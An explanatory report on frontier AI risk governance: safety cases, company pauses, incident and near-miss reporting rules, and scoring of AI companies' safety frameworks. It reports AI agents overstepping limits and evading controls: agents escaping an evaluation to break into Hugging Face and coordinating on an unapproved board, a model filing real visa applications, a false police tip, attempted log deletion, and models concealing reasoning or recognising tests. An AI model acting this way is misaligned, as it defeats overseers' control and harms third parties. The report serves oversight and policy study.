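In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, the model stays in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work before it goes to customers.

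The company relies on different safeguards at each stage. During training, when it knows least about how the model will behave, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to real systems, isolation offers less protection, so the company has to rely more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. The review before employees get the model may be the most important, since a harmful agent inside the company could do damage before any customer has seen it. Under the rules introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster, by contrast, the operator needed outside approval before it started work.

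On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors to complement its safety cases, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the others, because if a model could hide its reasoning, "has not attempted subversion" would only mean that nobody had noticed an attempt.

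OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks that talk of auditing safety cases may be premature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, whereas HSE inspectors could draw on decades of knowledge about how gas burns.

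### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case, with a chain of claims, evidence for each and a list of limitations. In its section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. It supports the second claim with four arguments, each with a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together give strong support, but only if they don't share a flaw, as with layers of protection. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

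In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

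Those findings are compatible. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, a developer can deploy it without knowing whether it would try to, but the developer needs to know once the model gains that capability.

The same arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose the chance of serious misalignment could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, but a misaligned model of this generation would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is between 1 in a million and 3 in 100,000, which is low either way. If a later model would have a 1 in 10 chance, the same uncertainty gives a risk of between 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 100. The argument that the model is safe now depends entirely on the evidence about alignment, even though that evidence is no worse than before.

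METR's staff describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

A second METR review, of the section on AI systems that automate research, drew on much more non-public information and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for the next model, which can be only a few months away.

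### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes decided to wait in 2026. The table lists the main pauses, including one in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

| Period | What stopped | What the company was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos-class models | Stronger safeguards against cyberattacks |
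| August | Some of OpenAI's work on its Astra model, two weeks of reinforcement learning and its largest planned run | Stricter security |
| From 20 September, for 11 days | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | A response to the model that had reached the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment |

The Astra pause is the clearest case of a written threshold leading to action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability. In August, OpenAI assessed Astra and found that it might meet that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI then paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.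 However, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and a threshold protects less if the company can move it when a model gets close.

### Recording a decision to proceed, delay or stop

Whatever a company decides, a reader should later be able to see who decided, on what evidence, and how much risk remained. The imaginary developer with customers in hospitals and electricity companies might record this:

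- **Decision:** Proceed with the hospitals on 15 March. Delay the electricity companies by five weeks. The committee considered stopping the release altogether and rejected it.
- **Who decided:** The chief executive, after the head of risk recommended delaying both groups. The record includes her reasons for disagreeing.
- **Evidence:** The safety case of 1 March, the outside testers' report, and a list of tests that the team ran out of time to do.
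- **Residual risk:** "Moderate" for a fault that affects many hospitals at once. The likelihood is not yet measurable, and the main assumption is that doctors will keep checking the output.
- **Conditions:** Monitoring stays on. The head of risk can suspend access without asking anyone.
- **Next review:** 15 June, or sooner if the model changes or a serious fault occurs.

Disagreement is the most useful thing to record, because a board would want to know if, for example, the chief executive had overruled the head of risk on five releases in a row. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy gives several senior people and bodies, including its board, a chance to veto major advances. To judge whether such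 arrangements work, outsiders need to know how often anyone has said no.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company therefore moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision.

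That paragraph states the decision and the reason, but not the residual risk or a test for when the work is good enough to resume. Techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence that the delay was real, also in that post, is that Anthropic had mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

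Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the forecasters' model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because he was considering how far the delay set Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters were estimating how much time it gained for everyone else.

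Neither figure shows whether the delay met its stated purpose. The delay reduced a risk if Anthropic used the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. If the security work was unfinished in January and training began anyway, the delay achieved very little. Outsiders could tell which happened only from a record of the standard and the evidence that Anthropic had met it.

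Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The forecasters expect this to have a larger effect, and estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would add about two months.

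Lifland would go further. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than block a model until its safety catches up, because he expects unavoidable arguments over which models to block, given the current science of risk assessment. An inspector could check compliance with a computing limit without judging whether a safety case was convincing, but the limit would apply equally to companies with good safety cases.

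## Reporting and learning from incidents and near-misses

Even a company that decides carefully whether to release a model will get some of its assumptions wrong. It may find out through an accident or through a near-miss, an event that could easily have caused an incident but didn't. Learning from near-misses is less harmful than learning from accidents, but other companies benefit only if someone tells them what happened.

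### Accidents that had almost happened before

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

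The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem within about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so 18 months later, when the same sequence of events damaged the reactor core at Three Mile Island.

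Disasters are too rare to be an industry's only source of lessons. If pilots or operators make a certain mistake 200 times a year, and it ends in disaster once in 10,000 times, the industry will have a disaster about every 50 years but 200 chances a year to notice the mistake. Since no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, near-misses are some of the best evidence available.

Incident and near-miss records can be misleading. On the day in 2010 when a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, managers were on board partly to celebrate seven years without a serious injury at work. Falls and blowouts have different causes, so a good record on falls was weak evidence that the rig was safe from a blowout. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when work becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report problems.

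### How aviation and nuclear power got people to report

After the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots to report close calls. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which could not penalise them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's staff remove identifying details, then send out alerts and publish lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

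The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, establishes their probable cause and recommends changes. It is independent of the FAA and cannot fine anyone or write rules. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It collects reports from every plant, works out which events matter to other plants, and visits plants to check whether they have acted on the lessons. Operators created a worldwide association after Chernobyl. Operators had a selfish reason to help each other, since an accident at one plant could lead governments to close the rest. AI companies have some of the same incentive, but they also compete directly with the firms that would learn from their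 mistakes.

People reported because the recipient could not punish them, their names stayed confidential, and they gained some protection. They also saw results, such as a bulletin about a confusing chart they had complained about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine similar choices for AI, including whether reports should go to a regulator and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.

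### What the Berkeley guidance asks companies to disclose

In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues ask organisations to report risk factors as well as incidents. By the time it deploys a system, a developer should disclose what its risk assessment found, even if it can say only that a possible risk needs more research. Outsiders learn how the system could harm individuals, groups, other organisations or society, for example through correlated failure. Staff also learn how it could harm the organisation itself, such as through lost trust or low morale.

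The disclosures include possible misuses but leave out non-obvious details that would help an attacker. Suppose testers get a model to help plan an attack on the software that runs power grids. The developer could tell all its customers that this had happened, what kind of software was at risk, and whether a safeguard now blocked such requests. It would withhold the requests that worked and describe the software flaw only to people who could fix it. For borderline details, Barrett and colleagues refer developers to questions published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

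A manager could abuse this exception by labeling an embarrassing failure as sensitive. An outside reviewer who sees the full version can check for this, as METR did when it read the examples Anthropic withheld from its public risk report.

Barrett and colleagues want organisations to report an incident by filling in as many fields as they can from a classification used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents. The fields include what happened and the type and severity of the harm. The guidance sets no deadline and lets the organisation decide who should receive the report. It has no separate instruction on near-misses, although the database accepts them.

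### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It contains ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
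| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

An event is a "control incident" if it meets all of these conditions:

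- One or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions".
- The actions "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures".
- The operator imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

No one outside the company has to be affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

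"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. If an outside attacker tricks an agent into an action, the agencies treat it as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the boundaries of this definition.

| Case | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent testing a payroll program buys $40,000 of computing time on the company's account | Control incident | Nobody told it to spend money, and the purchase was outside its task |
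| An agent tries to delete its activity log, but a permission check stops it | Near-miss | The control held, but one wrong setting would have let the deletion through |
| A stranger hides instructions in a referral document, and a hospital's agent emails out patient records | Cybersecurity incident only | An attacker directed the action |

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation was grading them. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

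The break-in was a control incident, because no outsider directed the agents and they got past measures meant to keep them within their task. It was also a cybersecurity incident, because the agents targeted someone else's computers. An event can be both under the agencies' definitions.

Excluding attacks makes sense for research, because a company fixes an agent that follows an attacker's instructions differently from one that breaks rules unprompted. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, likewise calls the two very different events. But on the first day, the hospital in the third case may not know whether its agent followed hidden instructions or acted unprompted. It would do better to report what happened immediately and classify it after someone has read the logs.

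The definitions also leave out ordinary malfunctions. If the hospital's tool writes a wrong dose while doing its assigned task, the error is neither a control incident nor a control near-miss, even if it kills someone, because the tool hasn't compromised any control.

### Severity, evidence and the decision to restart

The definition of a control incident also covers events much milder than the Hugging Face break-in. In one, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them.

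A severity scale would separate these events. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores as an area for future work. Until that work is done, two companies could rate the same event differently, which would make their combined figures unreliable.

*Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes a possible model from cybersecurity, a US system that scores incidents from 0 to 100 using a weighted average of eight categories, such as recoverability and potential impact. But averaging can give a serious near-miss a low score. If the categories had equal weight, an event that scored 100 for potential impact and 0 for everything else would score only 12.5 overall.

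On the nuclear event scale, a near-accident at a nuclear plant with no safeguards left can rate a 3 out of 7 even if no radioactive material escapes. A scale for AI incidents could similarly record how many safeguards failed and how many remained.

Evidence matters more than usual because an AI system may respond differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes. The agencies therefore want companies to preserve the model, its test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can secretly alter, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The records should include actions the system blocked, which may be the only trace of a near-miss. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

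Organisations affected by an incident need to keep records too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, points out that many of them delete logs after 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days, which would have left six days to save those logs. Google took about four months to confirm another breach.

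Before **restarting**, the company should fix the fault, check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A successful replay shows that the controls can stop the same sequence of actions, but a slightly different one might still get through. The company also records its decision to restart and the residual risk it has accepted. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before work resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

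If a developer responds to an incident that happened during training by simply penalising the behaviour, the model might learn to hide it. The agencies ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The company first reports to the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, including those the agent only passed through. After meeting its legal duties, the company can voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which a list of compromised computers would not explain.

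### Deadlines in California, New York and Europe

Legal reporting rules cover a narrower set of events. The table compares them with the October practices.

| Source | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The same incidents as in California |
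| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | "Serious incidents" involving the model |
| October 2026 practices | None | Control incidents and near-misses |

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law:

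- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

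The Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable under this definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Only the clause on deception could apply. The agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, but lawyers could argue about whether this was deception and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better. If a hospital's tool wrote a fatal dose, that would also be easier to report in Europe, where a death can qualify without any loss of control.

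The deception clause is the only part of California's list that covers an event before it causes harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near-misses. A company whose agent tried and failed to delete its log would therefore probably not have to report the attempt under these rules.

Short reporting deadlines also do little about slow detection. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company didn't notice for 72 days. If a law had required the company to report the event within 72 hours of discovering it, the authorities could still have waited 75 days to hear about it. With a 15-day limit, they could have waited 87 days. Halving the detection time would have saved 36 days, compared with the 12 days saved by shortening the limit from 15 days to 72 hours.

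Automated monitoring will not find everything, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. A company can therefore shorten the delay by making it easy for outsiders to complain. The October practices include providing a channel for complaints from affected third parties.

The White House's new AI task force went further in October and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer.

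### Why companies might keep quiet

Liability is the most obvious reason for companies not to report incidents candidly. Hoefer observes that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers need this information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show what the company knew. The October practices do not address legal privilege, and the *National Law Review* advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. That may protect a company in court, but it also gives lawyers a reason to stop engineers from sharing what they learned.

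*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith, to firms that disclose near-misses. But a careless company could use such disclosures to escape the consequences of its conduct. Aviation limits this risk by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. An AI rule could similarly bar the use of near-miss reports as evidence in court, while letting victims of an actual accident sue on other evidence.

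Aviation's confidentiality would be harder to copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage reporting. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot's identity because there are many pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier agents. Anyone reading about 700 agents attacking a well-known website could guess which company had trained them. Anonymity could still protect an individual engineer, because there are thousands of engineers.

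Secrecy is easier to justify when a report would help an attacker or a rival. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a warning that reached one company, as the 1974 warning reached United's pilots, would now reach the others.

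**Without an independent investigator**, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was the nearest thing to an NTSB inquiry. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the investigation showed events had been much worse than OpenAI's first announcements implied. But METR, a non-profit, depends on a company's cooperation, while the NTSB can demand records and testimony.

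A permanent investigator would have had many incidents to examine in 2026. Between July and October, four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, by the Mitiga executive's count. His full tally, which includes other documented cases, came to more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside organisation.

### What NIST plans next

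In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621, announced in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, and asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms.

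NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Part B could cover the hospital's wrong dose, which the October definitions leave out.

NIST also plans to examine what AI systems should log and how organisations should share evidence. Participants pointed out that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain private information, so keeping everything indefinitely could compromise privacy. A new group of developers, users and other interested parties will exchange lessons and practise responding to simulated incidents.

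NIST has set no deadlines for this work. Part A can build on long-established cybersecurity practice, but Part B has much less to build on, so its guidance on malfunctions may well take longer.

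## How AI companies' own safety frameworks compare with the standards

Standards bodies work slowly, and AI companies have meanwhile written their own rules for severe risks. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company can revise its framework at any time, while ISO usually reviews a standard every five years. The frameworks are therefore more specific about frontier AI than the standards, but each company also decides what to leave out.

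### Five frameworks beside four standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led team, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with four international standards. These are ISO 31000, its AI adaptation ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety, and ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices. The team compared documents and did not investigate what the companies do in practice.

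| Stage | What the frameworks offer | What the standards ask for and frameworks often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Channels for reporting breaches; tests by outsiders | Top management that answers for risk, a separate body that oversees it, and enough resources for the work |
| Criteria | Thresholds that trigger set safeguards | Reasons for each threshold, in terms of likelihood and severity |
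| Identification | A ready list of severe risks, such as biological weapons | A procedure that could find risks missing from the list |
| Analysis | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones | Several methods, and a link from test results to risk |
| Evaluation | Definite outcomes, such as "do not release" | A record of how the company reached its verdict |
| Treatment | Safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters | Reasons for choosing them, and a judgement on residual risk |

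On **responsibility**, the standards separate the people who manage risk from the people who oversee them. The companies' frameworks name various officers and committees but don't always make clear which of the two jobs each has. The frameworks go further on outside testing, which risk-management standards rarely mention. Some also set up procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address.

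The **criteria** in the frameworks are mostly capability thresholds, and companies seldom explain why they set them where they did. Anthropic was among the more open, saying that it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. But its framework had one "level 4" for weapons and another for AI research, and did not make clear whether both represented the same amount of risk.

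For **identification**, OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are clearer than those in most frameworks, but requiring a risk to be measurable conflicts with the Berkeley advice to keep tracking risks that nobody can measure yet.

Under ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, the maker of an infusion pump can reuse the risk **analysis** for a similar pump only after systematically checking how the differences could create danger. Meta and Anthropic also use earlier or comparable models to decide which tests a new model needs, but it is unclear from their frameworks whether they check the differences in the same way. Such a check matters because a new model might score the same as its predecessor on a chemistry test but, unlike the older model, be able to work for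 ten hours without supervision.

Test results are also hard to convert into estimates of risk. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about viruses correctly, and its predecessor answered 50. Under a framework, the higher score might cross a threshold and trigger stricter filters. A standard would also have the company estimate how much more likely an attack has become and how many people it could kill. Frameworks rarely call for these estimates or explain how to combine a worrying result on one test with a reassuring one on another.

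At the **evaluation** stage, Guide 51 calls for judging the risk both before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft does this, but most of the five frameworks do not clearly distinguish the two judgements. Guide 51 also ranks **treatments**, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. It gives little guidance on which filter to put on a language model, and the frameworks are more useful for that.

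The standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models because the first step is to define the intended use. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that companies could at least take this step for models their own staff use, since they know exactly what those models are for.

In the 2026 paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues sort the remaining difficulties by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and some because companies don't do what everyone agrees they should. Only scientific disagreement is a good reason to wait for more research.

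### SaferAI's attempt to combine them

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit SaferAI tried to combine the AI companies' approach with that of older industries. The framework has four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. It takes the "if-then" commitment from the companies, under which a model that reaches a specified capability must have a specified safeguard. It also adopts older industries' practice of stating a limit on risk and having a management structure to enforce it.

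Once the developer has set this limit, called a risk tolerance, it chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous the model has become, and a key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. An imaginary developer could use them like this:

1. It decides to accept less than a 1% chance a year of its model causing over $500 million in damage through hacking.
2. It works out, step by step, how hackers could use the model to do that much damage.
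3. It concludes that the risk becomes serious once the model can complete half of a set of expert hacking tasks. This is the threshold for the risk indicator.
4. It calculates that, at that level, filters that stop 99% of misuse attempts would keep the yearly chance at 0.8%. This is the required level for the control indicator.
5. The model reaches the threshold, but the filters stop only 96% of attempts. Four times as many now get through, so the chance rises to about 3.2%, and the developer pauses until the filters improve.

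A company framework would usually contain something like step 3 and a general description of step 4. Without the explicit tolerance from step 1, an outsider cannot tell whether 96% is good enough. An explicit tolerance also makes it easier to notice if the company later relaxes its standards.

The calculation in step 4 is the weak point because it depends on guesses about how many attackers there are, as does Koessler and colleagues' method for setting capability thresholds.

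### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI researchers then turned the proposal into a marking scheme. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two more checked them for consistency, and the team published quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores.

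Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
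|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The right-hand column helps distinguish the causes of low scores. In governance, good commitments exist, but most companies have not adopted them. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, although banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. In analysis, even the best commitments are weak, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet.

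Some of the lowest scores were for basic steps in the risk-management cycle. Nine companies made no commitment to look for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped would help.

Every company also scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research goes some way towards such a promise.

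A framework can score well without making anybody safer, because the criteria give marks for having a process, whatever its quality. A company could earn marks for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score badly.

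Scores also depend on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Their benchmark comes from SaferAI's own proposal, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's ideas. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which placed third.

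Their scores do not cover the changes Anthropic made in 2026. The closest later assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but its criteria are broader, so the results are not directly comparable. None of the nine companies it graded earned better than a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic again came first and OpenAI second, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

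The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, much the same gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because no standardised audit exists.

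### What companies report to the OECD

Companies also describe their practices to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) through a voluntary reporting scheme that it runs at the request of the G7 countries. *Inside AI risk management*, by OECD staff (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), discusses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The reports cover seven themes, including how the organisations identify and evaluate risks, protect their systems, manage incidents and mark AI-generated content.

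The OECD simplified the scheme in 2026. For several questions, organisations now tick boxes for the practices they use and describe how they carry them out. This makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice, which is difficult with company safety frameworks because each uses its own vocabulary. The scheme also includes companies that deploy AI and smaller firms that would not write a frontier safety framework.

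But a ticked box for adversarial testing could mean two months of work by specialists or an afternoon of work by the product team. Participation is voluntary and organisations write their own reports, so the results probably make industry practice look better than it is. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

### How the frameworks have changed

Companies wrote their frameworks in the expectation of revising them. Some revisions have made the commitments weaker or vaguer.

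| Company and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would have outsiders test its safeguards | "May" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI, the same versions | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI research gave an example, twice the 2020–2024 pace | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
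| Google DeepMind, the same versions | Named three councils with a role in governance | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Implied a pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No longer implies a pause |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Changes in wording do not prove that the companies changed their conduct, and some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. The new version of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors already offer. If every company does this, each can cite the others to justify lowering its own standards.

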